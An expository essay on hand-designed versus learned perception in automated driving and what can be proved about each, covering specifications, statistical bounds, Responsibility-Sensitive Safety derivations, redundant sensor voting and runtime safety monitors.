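# Hand-designed and learned perception in safety-critical AI, and what can be proved about each

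## Hand-designed and learned perception, and what counts as a guarantee

In robotics and automated driving, perception is the step that turns sensor signals into information a system acts on. A parking sensor does this when it converts the delay of an echo into a distance, and so does a neural network that converts a camera image into a steering angle. In engineered perception, people specify the method in advance, or at least the outputs and their meaning, such as a distance in metres or a box around a pedestrian. Emergent perception consists of the internal representations that a network forms in training, to which its designers assigned no meaning.

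The distinction matters most in safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses that term for systems, such as anti-lock brakes and reactor shutdown systems, whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. Engineers of such systems have to show that the risk is tolerable. How much they can show about a machine that perceives depends on whether its perception is hand-designed or learned, and a small task illustrates why.

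### A car that must stop

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle and must stop before reaching it. Whether it still can depends on its distance *d* from the obstacle and its speed *v*. Together these make up the state, meaning the physical quantities that determine whether a situation is safe. (A fuller model would also include tyre grip and the slope of the road.) Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a gap that is long enough in a side street may be too short on a motorway.

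The car can measure *v* fairly directly from its wheels. For *d* it has only camera pixels or radar echoes, and some part of the system has to turn these into a braking decision. The same distance can produce countless different images, depending on the light, the rain and the obstacle. A single image can also fit more than one distance, because a small object nearby and a large one far away may fill the same pixels.

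US regulation already contains a version of this task. In 2024 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises what a car must do: avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians by day and in the dark, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. None of these requirements prescribes a method of perception. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, though in March 2026 the Department of Transportation was preparing a proposal to give them two more years.

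Braking is also not a single decision. The car repeats a cycle many times a second. Write *s* for the state (*d*, *v*) and *w* for everything else that affects the sensor, such as weather and light. Then:

- the sensor produces an observation, *o* = *h*(*s*, *w*)
- perception produces an estimate of the state, *ŝ* = *g*(*o*)
- the controller produces a command, *u* = *k*(*ŝ*)
- the vehicle moves to a new state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *u*)

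Together, these parts form the closed loop, in which each action changes the next observation. In a network trained to map pixels directly to braking commands, *g* and *k* merge into one function from *o* to *u*, and *ŝ* may not appear at all.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built a simulator around this cycle to test NVIDIA's network, which steers a car from a camera image. The simulator feeds the network a frame of recorded video, passes the steering command to a model of the vehicle's motion, shifts the next frame to approximate the view from the new position, and repeats. When the virtual car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator puts it back and counts an intervention. An open-loop test would only compare the network's output with a human driver's on the recorded frames, so the network's errors would not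 affect later frames. For this reason, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, say that open-loop measures of how far a planned path departs from the recorded one are limited evidence of safe driving.

### Sensor, algorithm and interface

People can separately design the sensor, the algorithm that interprets its signal, and the interface that passes the result to the rest of the machine. They often use the term "hand-designed perception" without making clear which of these they mean.

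An ultrasonic parking sensor emits a pulse and times the echo. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from an object 3.4 metres away. The sensor therefore measures distance almost directly, but only at close range. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 7 centimetres to 4 or 5 metres. A camera measures brightness and colour, and a later step must infer the distance. Manufacturers differ on how much to leave to inference. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis carry radar and lidar (laser ranging) as well as cameras, while Tesla's carry only cameras.

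A hand-designed algorithm can calculate the distance *d* to an obstacle from the images of two cameras mounted a distance *b* apart. The obstacle appears at slightly different positions in the two images. If the shift is *δ* pixels and the focal length is *f* pixels, geometry gives *d* = *f*·*b*/*δ*. With *f* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means 30 metres, and a one-pixel error changes that to about 33 or 27 metres. An engineer can use the formula to work out the effect of any such error. But the algorithm must first match the same point across both images. This can fail on a blank wall or in glare, and the formula will then give a wrong distance with no sign of the error. A network could instead learn from labelled examples to output *d* from the same two images, without anyone writing the steps of the calculation.

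The designed interface survives that swap. It is a fixed list of named outputs, such as objects, lanes and distances, that one part of a system passes to another. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical modular pipeline as a chain of parts joined by carefully specified interfaces. Perception outputs the positions and speeds of surrounding objects, prediction forecasts where they will go over several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering and braking. They add that each module may use machine learning. In the typical architecture that the National Academies describe, the perception subsystem alone has eight computer-vision components. The modules that fuse their outputs can also be learned, as can the planner and the controller. So every module in a "modular" car may be learned, with only the interface left from the original hand design.

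Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that hard-coded interfaces let engineers assure each part independently and replace one without assuring the whole system again, provided each part performs to its specification. They also note that when prediction steers perception and planning feeds back into prediction, circular reasoning between modules can produce bad behaviour even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible. When a part is a trained network, much also depends on whether it meets its specification, because an interface defines what a number is supposed to mean but doesn't ensure that the number is correct.

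### From geometry to vision-language-action models

The designs in use and in research differ mainly in where, between sensor and brakes, the human-given names stop.

People wrote every step of geometric algorithms such as echo timing and stereo triangulation, so each step has a name. Bojarski and colleagues recall that the older practice for recognising objects, rather than measuring them, was a hybrid in which hand-crafted feature extraction was followed by a classifier.

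Learned detectors also learn their features in training. People draw a box around each object in a large set of images and attach a class label, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes and labels match theirs. This counts as engineered perception by the definitions above because people fixed the outputs and their meaning, but the features inside the detector are emergent. The interface doesn't have to be a list of objects. DeepDriving, which Guan and colleagues place between hand-engineered perception and direct control, used a network to predict "affordances", a few quantities that bear directly on driving, such as the distance to the car ahead.

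The whole chain can also be trained together and still output objects and maps. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, UniAD, which converts images from several cameras into a grid of features laid out as if from above. One part detects and tracks other road users, another maps lanes and crossings, and two more forecast how the road users will move and which patches of ground they will occupy. The parts pass each other queries instead of boxes. Each query is a learned list of numbers that stands for one object or road element, and the network can also decode it into a box or a lane for people to inspect. The planner combines the query for the car itself with a command (left, right or straight on), uses the overhead features directly, and outputs waypoints. A hand-written optimisation then adjusts the waypoints, balancing closeness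 to the original plan against a penalty for coming near ground that is forecast to be occupied.

In the braking task, the obstacle can therefore affect the final plan in two ways. If the occupancy forecast contains it, the penalty pushes the waypoints away from it, but the planner weighs that penalty against another cost rather than prohibiting a collision. If the forecast misses it, the unnamed features may still have shaped the plan, but no named output shows whether they did. The *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)* page that accompanies the code describes the system as a "modular end-to-end model", so a system can be both modular and end-to-end. Guan and colleagues find the term "end-to-end" overloaded and apply it to any system that training optimises as a whole for the final driving action or path, with or without objects and maps as intermediate outputs.

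The NVIDIA network from 2016 has no such intermediate outputs. It passes a camera image through a hard-coded normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with about 250,000 parameters, and outputs a single number, the inverse of the turning radius. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and what a human driver did (or, for artificially shifted images, what would bring the car back to its lane). Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid the need to recognise "human-designated features" such as lane markings or other cars. They intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the later ones to steer, but noted that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two. In a follow-up paper on what the network bases its steering on, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) found that bushes along the edge of the road were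 among the things that influenced the steering. This is an example of emergent perception, since an engineer would probably not have thought to list bushes as a feature.

Vision-language-action models are the newest family. They extend a network trained on images and text to output a driving path. Abbaspour and colleagues describe two examples, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1, that pair a fast mode for immediate control with a slower one that reasons step by step in words about rare or complex scenes. A sentence about a stopped lorry ahead resembles a named output but does not come from a fixed list. Guan and colleagues count whether the path actually depends on such a sentence among the field's open problems.

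### What a specification needs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the braking car, it might read: if the car starts from a state in which stopping is physically possible, then *d* > 0 at every later moment. The condition is needed because no car could keep *d* > 0 if a mattress fell off a lorry two metres in front of it. Every term in the statement is a physical quantity with a unit.

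A requirement to apply the brakes for every image that shows an obstacle too close has to specify which images those are. *CAMUS* (2019), which is about perception in general, points out that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which. (A one-megapixel colour image has 256 to the power of three million possible values, a number with more than seven million digits.) Anyone who could work out the number and positions of pedestrians from the pixels without mistakes would already have solved the problem that the specification was meant to help with. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to missing vocabulary and calls it the grounding problem. A statement in formal logic needs constants, predicates and functions, and a pixel array provides none.

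In practice, the training set serves as a learned component's specification. The National Academies observe that it replaces the written functional specification an ordinary component has, and that it is always incomplete because examples can never cover every possible input.

Engineers who want more than examples write the requirement in terms of things that already have names, such as the objects in a perception system's output. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes requiring that every detected object have a class name such as Car, Pedestrian or Cyclist. The motivation is the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian but the software never settled on one class for her and so could not predict her path. The rule covers only detected objects, so a system can satisfy it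 even if it misses an object entirely.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) applies the guarantee to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, because some misclassifications matter far more than others. A vehicle that mistakes a parked van for a lorry should still brake, but it may not if it mistakes the van for a shadow. A third approach describes the scene in named quantities, such as position, and uses a model to generate the matching images. *Generate and Verify* (2020) does this with a trained decoder, so a proof about a range of positions covers every image the decoder produces for that range.

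The rule that *d* must stay above zero applies to the car whatever is inside it, so a network that maps pixels directly to control still has a specification to meet. But the network has no named intermediate quantity where an engineer could split the problem in two and prove something about each half.

A specification also needs to state where it applies. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is meant to work, such as freeways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the car checks whether it is inside this domain and drives only if it is. But the National Academies point out that this check may itself rely on computer vision, to look for fog or measure the light, and so be subject to computer vision's errors. Surprises can also occur inside the domain. Their report distinguishes closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and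 modelled, from open ones, where unfamiliar kinds of objects can appear on an approved road in approved weather.

### Five strengths of assurance

People use "guarantee" to mean very different things. The National Academies define safety as a matter of degree. They consider a system safe when its risk, the combined frequency and severity of harm, is below a level that society tolerates. Evidence that a system meets this standard comes in at least five strengths.

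An unconditional theorem about code holds for every input. Suppose the last line of a braking program clips the requested pressure to between zero and a maximum. A short proof then shows that the program never requests more than the maximum, whatever the camera delivers. The proof assumes that the processor executes the code as written, so the theorem is not strictly unconditional. The proof also does not model the road, so it does not show that the car will stop.

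A conditional guarantee can apply to real driving if it assumes something about the conditions there. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes work by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his team on perception contracts, which bound how far perception may err. If the estimate stays within a stated band around the true value, the team can prove that the vehicle stays safe. In the braking task, the band might allow the car to overestimate *d* by at most two metres, and the controller would brake early enough to absorb that error. The proof is as certain as that of any other theorem, so the remaining doubt is whether the estimate stays within the band in conditions such as fog, rain and glare.

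A statistical bound rests on a premise about sampling. If a car completes *n* independent test stops without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand stops without a failure therefore support a bound of about one in a thousand. The National Academies cite an expectation that critical subsystems have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. If that rate is per hour, demonstrating it this way would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The tests must also resemble later use, and the National Academies warn that statistical guarantees for learned models rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

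A track record describes what happened in actual use. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies translate into one person flying daily for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The great strength of that figure is that it doesn't depend on laboratory assumptions. But it describes the aircraft, crews and routes of that year, and when a car's software changes every few weeks, it is hard to say which version its track record applies to.

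A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning behind each claim. For the braking car, the top claim might rest on separate claims about the brakes, the controller and the perception system, each with its own proofs, tests or driving data. Such arguments tend to be weakest where one claim is supposed to support another. *The missing link* (2021) was written to connect the claim about the whole vehicle to the claim about its perception component. Earlier work had said that the perception requirements should come from the vehicle requirements, but had not detailed how.

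This order does not reflect usefulness. The theorem about brake pressure is nearly beyond doubt but matters little to a pedestrian. A safety case addresses what the pedestrian cares about, though every step leaves room for judgement. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) list finding a rigorous and practical way to obtain guarantees among the most prominent challenges for learned components. We therefore need to ask which of these assurances anyone can obtain for each design, from stereo geometry to vision-language-action models, and what that would require.

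Both approaches have drawbacks. A list of objects leaves out anything it has no entry for, and Hu and colleagues warn that separately built modules lose information and accumulate errors. The NVIDIA team argued in 2016 that people choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because they are easy to interpret, and that these are not necessarily the best goals for driving. Hu and colleagues also want to train for the final plan, but they consider the most direct version, which goes from sensors to path without supervised perception, inadequate for safety guarantees in busy city traffic.

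## Proofs that start from designed sensing and a named scene

The braking car is safe as long as its distance *d* from the obstacle stays above zero. Safety is easiest to prove when the sensor measuring *d* has a known error limit, as a few kinds of sensor do by design.

### Sensing with a known error limit

Aviation has the most developed example. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals. Receivers certified for instrument approaches also calculate a protection level, a distance from the calculated position within which the true position should lie, except with some very small probability. Each type of approach has an alert limit, the largest tolerable error. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver warns the crew not to rely on it. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the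 alert limit without a timely warning. For approaches down to 200 feet, international standards set a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, a vertical alert limit of at most 35 metres, an integrity risk of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach and a six-second deadline for the warning.

Receivers that use satellite-based correction signals calculate a protection level by multiplying the estimated standard deviation of the vertical error by 5.33, because only about one in ten million errors in a normal distribution would be larger than that. A standard deviation of 4 metres gives a protection level of 21 metres, and the approach can go ahead. If the standard deviation is 7 metres, the protection level is 37 metres and the crew cannot fly the approach, even if the actual error is tiny. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than the normal distribution allows. That assumption can fail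 between tall buildings, where a receiver picks up reflected signals.

Factories use a simpler device, a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane near the floor, times the reflections, and stops a machine when anything enters a set zone around it. An engineer sizes the zone by multiplying an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second by the time the scanner and machine together need to stop, then adding an allowance for a person who reaches over the beam. If that time is half a second, the zone extends 0.8 metres plus the allowance. The calculation assumes that people walk rather than run, that they cross the plane of the beam, and that their clothes reflect enough light. The scanner only has to detect that something is in the zone, because the machine stops for a pallet as well as a person. A car using the same rule would stop for harmless objects, such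 as plastic bags, whenever they were within its braking distance.

Geometric estimation can also locate an object whose shape is known. Suppose a lidar returns a cloud of points from a parked van, and the car has a three-dimensional model of that van. Software searches for the position and orientation that minimize the error between the model and the points, but the usual search methods can return a poor fit without warning. Luca Carlone and colleagues at MIT have developed estimators that can certify when their answer is the best fit. These estimators solve an easier version of the problem, whose minimum error is never higher than that of the original. If the answer's error equals this minimum, no better fit exists, and the software can certify the answer. Otherwise, it reports that it has no certificate. Even a certified fit gives the van's true position only if enough of the points came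 from the van and the software matched most of them to the right parts of the model.

In each of these methods, physics or geometry links the signal to the quantity being measured, so an engineer can calculate how much an error in the signal changes the estimate. No such formula links pixels to the word "pedestrian", so none of these methods can recognise a pedestrian. A proof about traffic therefore has to start from a scene in which another part of the system has already identified the road users and measured their positions.

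### Deriving a safe distance

The best-known proof of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, because they thought road testing could never prove a car safe enough. They estimated that human driving causes one fatal accident per million hours and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road, they estimated, would take about thirty billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software. A long test can also mislead, because a car that causes an accident once in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate, has about a 37% chance of driving 100 million hours without one.

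They also could not promise that a car would never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it. They instead set out to prove that the car would never cause an accident, starting with the familiar rule of keeping enough distance from the car in front.

Take two cars in one lane, the rear one at speed *v*₁ and the front one at speed *v*₂. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate *a* until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which is lower than *B*. The distances are:

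- rear car before it reacts: *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*²
- rear car while braking: (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*
- front car while braking: *v*₂² / 2*B*

The minimum safe distance is the sum of the first two minus the third, or zero if that is negative:

*d*min = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Comparing where the cars stop is enough. Once they reach the same speed, the front car stays slower because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

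When the car approaches a stationary obstacle, *v*₂ is zero. If the car starts at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s², it covers 10 + 0.25 metres before it brakes and 21²/10 = 44.1 metres while braking, so it needs 54.35 metres to stop.

The required distance depends heavily on the inputs. If a wet road cuts the braking rate to 3 m/s², the car needs 83.75 metres. If the obstacle is instead a car moving at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², its 25-metre stopping distance reduces the required gap to 29.35 metres. A perception system that measures the gap perfectly but mistakes a stationary car for a moving one can leave the driving software with little more than half the distance it needs.

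### From one moment to a whole journey

A safe distance now would be of little use if a manoeuvre that seems harmless could make a crash unavoidable ten minutes later. No computer can check every possible future of a traffic scene, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues looked for a rule that a car can check at each moment but that covers the whole journey.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" defines a moment as dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthways and sideways, since a collision needs both. Each car then owes a "proper response", which depends on which gap was safe just before the danger began. If the lengthways gap was safe, the rear car must brake within the response time. If the sideways gap was safe, both cars must stop drifting towards each other. A car that fails to respond properly before a collision is responsible for it, and sometimes both cars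 are.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. The car starts at a standstill or in a situation that is not dangerous. If the next moment isn't dangerous either, no collision can occur. If it is dangerous, the car has been making its proper response ever since the gap became too short. The safe distance was long enough for this response, so the cars can collide only if the other car failed to respond properly. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the car is never responsible for an accident. It can also check each neighbour separately and obey all the resulting limits at once, because braking both lengthways and sideways always satisfies them.

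This is a conditional guarantee in the sense used earlier, and it rests on a long list of conditions:

- the car knows the positions, speeds, lanes and rights of way around it
- it reacts within *ρ* seconds and can brake at the rate *b* on the road as it is
- hidden road users are no faster than a limit chosen for that spot
- the road has lanes or routes that the software has read correctly, or is an open area with its own, looser rules
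- the values chosen for *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B* are reasonable, which the authors want to settle with regulators

The theorem does not require other drivers to behave well. If one of them brakes harder than *B*, the theorem still holds because the definition assigns the crash to that driver.

### Not causing an accident and not having one

The proof does not rule out crashes when a car obeys RSS and its sensors work. The car may slide on ice that its braking parameter didn't allow for, or misread the layout of a junction. A pedestrian may step off the kerb against a red light when the car is too close to stop, in which case the car is not responsible under RSS.

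The model nevertheless includes pedestrians. On a residential street they have priority, and the software must assume that a person standing still might set off in any direction. With a reaction time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she could cover 50 centimetres before stopping again, so the car must always be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. But at a crossing where she has a red light, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she does step out while the car can still stop, it must brake, because under the model right of way "is given, not taken".

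One defence of the narrower claim is that we judge human drivers the same way. We don't blame a careful driver when a speeding car hits them from behind. A machine could guarantee that no harm ever occurs near it only by controlling everyone around it. Engineers can analyse road grip and brake wear by ordinary methods, drawing on long experience of failure rates. This defence works fairly well for brakes, which engineers can test on ice. It is less satisfying where the definition of blame had to be loosened so that the car could make progress.

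Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work through such a case. A child runs into the road from behind a parked car, and the camera detects her only when the approaching vehicle is less than 0.3 metres short of her path. To be certain of stopping in time, the vehicle would have to drive at less than one metre a second, slower than walking pace, even if it passed five metres to the side of the parked cars. The authors judge this too defensive. They substitute a rule under which the vehicle isn't responsible if it brakes properly as soon as the child appears and if, from then until the collision, its average speed is lower than hers. For a vehicle that passes at a sideways distance *x*, a constant speed of up to

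*v* = *b* (−*ρ* + √(*ρ*² + 2*x*/*b*))

satisfies the rule. With *b* = 5 m/s² and *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, five metres of clearance permits 5 metres a second (18 km/h), and two metres permits about 9 km/h. These speeds are still cautious by the standards of most drivers. But the theorem now allows the car to hit the child, provided that it does so slowly.

A similar judgement lets a car edge out of a parking lot when it can't see the whole street. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, it may assume that no hidden car exceeds, say, 60 km/h. Without such an assumption, the car could never leave.

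A system can also satisfy a rule about named quantities for the wrong reason. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes a car that must stay two metres away from pedestrians. The car's records show that it kept its distance, but it did so only because a pedestrian saw it coming and jumped clear. Dietterich proposes that cars look for such near misses by calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped.

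Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues end their account of the model by describing a utopia in which all road users verify that they will never be responsible for an accident. No accidents would then occur, because every accident has a responsible party by definition. This conclusion follows from the definitions, but some road users, such as toddlers and deer, cannot carry out the verification.

### When the scene is wrong

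RSS takes its input from a "sensing state", which lists lanes, barriers, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It gives a box, a speed and an acceleration for each moving object, and has a category for anything else in the way, such as an animal or a mattress. This interface is designed, but a network may fill it in. If a car's network maps pixels directly to steering, a separate component must supply the inputs to the RSS formula.

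If the error in an entry has a limit, the proof can allow for it with a margin. Suppose the estimated distance may be up to 10% too long. If the car needs 54.35 metres, the reading must be at least 54.35 × 1.1 = 59.8 metres. A perception contract applies the same idea to a whole closed loop. But if perception misses the obstacle altogether, there is no reading to add a margin to, and the car drives on as if the road were clear.

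Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of perception error. A system can miss an object, report one that isn't there, measure a real one inaccurately, or misclassify it, for example by confusing the colours of a traffic light. They also show that the size of a measurement error is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second and a vehicle is stopped 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car must immediately start to brake at 3 m/s². If the vehicle is on the hard shoulder, the car need not brake. A sideways error of five metres, or 3.3% of the distance to the vehicle, is enough to confuse the two cases. They therefore measure sideways positions relative to the lane, in units of lane width, so that an error large enough to change the decision is also numerically large.

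"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" allows perception occasional errors when only comfort is at stake. It defines a sensing system as "probably approximately correct" if, with a stated probability, the action chosen from the estimated scene is nearly as good as the best action in the true one. For safety, the paper argues that ordinary measurement errors should matter little, because a car that drives comfortably usually stays well clear of the minimum distances. It treats misses and ghosts as more serious. In a miss, the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one. In a ghost, it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one and may brake hard in front of following traffic. The paper sets a target probability for either mistake of less than 10⁻⁹ per hour, which at about 300 hours of driving a year is less than one mistake in 3.3 million years.

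### Three sensors and a vote

Showing this for a single perception system would take a billion hours of recordings. The proposed alternative is three subsystems, each built independently on a different technology, such as cameras, radar and lidar. A situation counts as dangerous when at least two of the three report danger.

Let *p* be the highest probability, per hour, that any one subsystem misses a danger. If failures were fully independent, two given subsystems would miss together with probability *p*² at most. To allow for some dependence, the authors multiply this by a constant *c*:

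P(both miss) ≤ *c* · *p*²

The vote produces a miss only if at least two of the three subsystems miss. The subsystems form three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*². With *p* = 10⁻⁵ and *c* = 1, this bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. The paper concludes that each subsystem needs a test set on the order of 10⁵ examples rather than 10⁹.

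Nearly all of this enormous reduction comes from *c*. With *p* = 10⁻⁵, *c* can be at most 1.67 to meet the target, so the radar may also miss a danger in only about one in 60,000 of the hours when the cameras miss one. If the radar missed one in 1 in 100 of those hours, *c* would be 1,000 and the bound would rise to 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target.

Dependence can arise even if the subsystems share only the driving conditions. Suppose that all misses occur in the hardest 1% of driving hours, such as rain at night, and that the subsystems fail independently within those hours. To average 10⁻⁵ overall, each must miss with probability 10⁻³ in a hard hour. Any given pair then misses together with probability 10⁻⁶ in a hard hour and 10⁻⁸ overall. This is 100 times *p*², so *c* is 100 and the system exceeds its target sixtyfold.

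Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of the sensors that *c* is small. Radar works in bad weather but may fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which rarely disturb a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss things in fog while lidar tends to report ghosts, and the vote treats these errors separately. They add that a lidar in heavy fog will make the car drive slowly, so a sudden stop does little harm. This is all plausible, but the paper does not measure *c*, and measuring it directly would bring back the original problem. The target allows each pair a joint failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb from the first section, demonstrating that rate would take about 18 billion hours without a joint failure.

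Other researchers who rely on diverse sensors are cautious about how much they gain. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, find it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but see no reason to expect this of several networks that interpret the same sensor. Fusion can also cause problems, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the software kept switching between conflicting labels for the victim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but write that it is difficult to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and estimate its size. A third sensor is therefore a good reason to expect fewer accidents, but no evidence supports inferring a figure of 10⁻⁹ from it.

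The authors want to test each new version of the perception software on recordings from human drivers, so that they don't have to drive the car again. This plan has a further weakness, because in a closed loop, a car that follows more closely than people do, or takes a different line through a bend, receives images that the human drivers never produced. The authors concede that the car's own driving affects what its sensors record, but they consider the effect minor and expect artificial variations of the data to cover it.

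### The monitor needs perception too

A rule like RSS is well suited to a monitor, which checks each action the main system proposes against the safe distances and brakes if the action would violate one. The main system can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because a short conventional program can override it.

Engineers can prove a great deal about such a program. Formal verification has traditionally needed a lot of expert work, but language models are getting better at proving theorems and writing verified software. If that continues, a manufacturer may be able to prove, with little expert work, that its monitor calculates the safe distance correctly for every input. But the monitor would still need *d* as an input, and a proof about its code does not make that number more accurate.

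Jha and colleagues at SRI International examine where a monitor could get its picture of the scene. One option is simple sensing of its own, like that of the collision warning and blind-spot functions in ordinary cars, which work fairly directly from radar and similar signals. Conventional methods are enough to assure such a monitor, but it intervenes only at the last second and has no information about the main system's plan. If the main system swings wide to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping monitor may steer the car back towards the cyclist.

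A better monitor would check the whole plan several moments ahead, which requires a picture of the scene nearly as rich as the main system's. If the monitor builds this picture with conventional software, the picture will probably be less accurate and cause false alarms. (If it were just as accurate, the main system could use the same software and would need no learned perception.) If the monitor uses machine learning, engineers have to assure a learned perception system after all, which the monitor was supposed to avoid. Jha and colleagues add that a second learned system would be expensive and would probably get less development and testing than the first, so it would deserve less trust.

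The dilemma is more serious in some settings than in others. A crude monitor is enough where stopping is always safe and false alarms do little harm, as with the factory scanner. On a road, a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision, and a monitor that brakes for every doubtful object would soon make the car unusable.

### A model that predicts its sensors

Jha and colleagues propose letting the monitor share the main system's sensors and much of its software, and concentrating on showing that the resulting model of the world is accurate enough. They call this model-centred assurance. The model must be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe according to the model is also safe in reality. It must therefore include every real hazard, though it may also include some that don't exist. It must also describe the world in ordinary terms, because a requirement such as "don't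 hit a pedestrian" cannot be checked against a network's internal variables. Emergent perception alone would therefore not be enough.

Perception systems usually take an image and infer the objects that caused it, although many different scenes could have produced the same image. Jha and colleagues want to reverse this direction. A model predicts what each sensor should report next, the sensor software returns the difference between the prediction and the reading, and the model adjusts. A lane detector, for instance, would start searching where the markings should be, based on their previous position, instead of searching each frame afresh. Engineers have long used this scheme in Kalman filters to track simple quantities such as position and speed. Jha and colleagues extend it to the types and intentions of objects.

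Small prediction errors suggest that the model is accurate, while a large one is a "surprise" that calls for investigation. Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the road and the object detector doesn't recognise it. The lorry still hides vehicles that the model predicts the camera will detect, so their sudden disappearance causes a surprise. The design could therefore reveal a missed object through its effect on the detection of others, which a distance margin cannot do.

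A second, slower level of the system handles surprises. It may ignore a sensor for a few frames, revise the model, or move the car, perhaps into the shade of a lorry when low sun dazzles the cameras. It can also use general knowledge to infer that a bicycle detected on a motorway, where the model had a van, is probably a picture on the van's rear doors, because bicycles are banned there. When a lorry blocks the view, this level can add a "ghost" vehicle behind it, so that the car avoids manoeuvres that would be dangerous if something were there. Jha and colleagues argue that such additions only ever make the model more cautious, so a mistake in this kind of reasoning cannot make the car less safe. This seems right for the ghost vehicle but not for the bicycle, because that inference removes an object from the scene, which would be dangerous if someone had ridden onto the motorway by mistake.

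They identify the scheme's main weakness themselves. If perception is blind to red cars, the sensors detect none, so the model contains and predicts none, and the prediction matches the sensor readings. Every measured error is small until the car hits a red car. A sensor that places every object ten feet too far to the left causes the same problem.

Jha and colleagues want to rule out such faults during development by driving a few million miles in simulation, where the true scene is available for comparison. They think this is feasible because the test only has to detect systematic blindness, not extremely rare events. It should work for red cars, which any sensible simulator includes, but it can't reveal blindness to things that the simulator omits or draws unrealistically. For planning, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that a simulator that matches reality for one driving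 policy may not match it for the next, because the new policy may provoke reactions from other drivers that nobody modelled.

The 2020 paper is purely conceptual and contains no mathematics or case study. Four years later, Bloomfield and Rushby still recommended using prediction to build an assured model, but they described assured perception as a longer-term challenge. For the near term, they turned to simple monitors, which the earlier paper had accepted only as a last line of defence. They proposed limiting each monitor to a very narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Within those limits, an automatic emergency brake is basically a classical control system with a simple sensor, and engineers can provide strong assurance for it.

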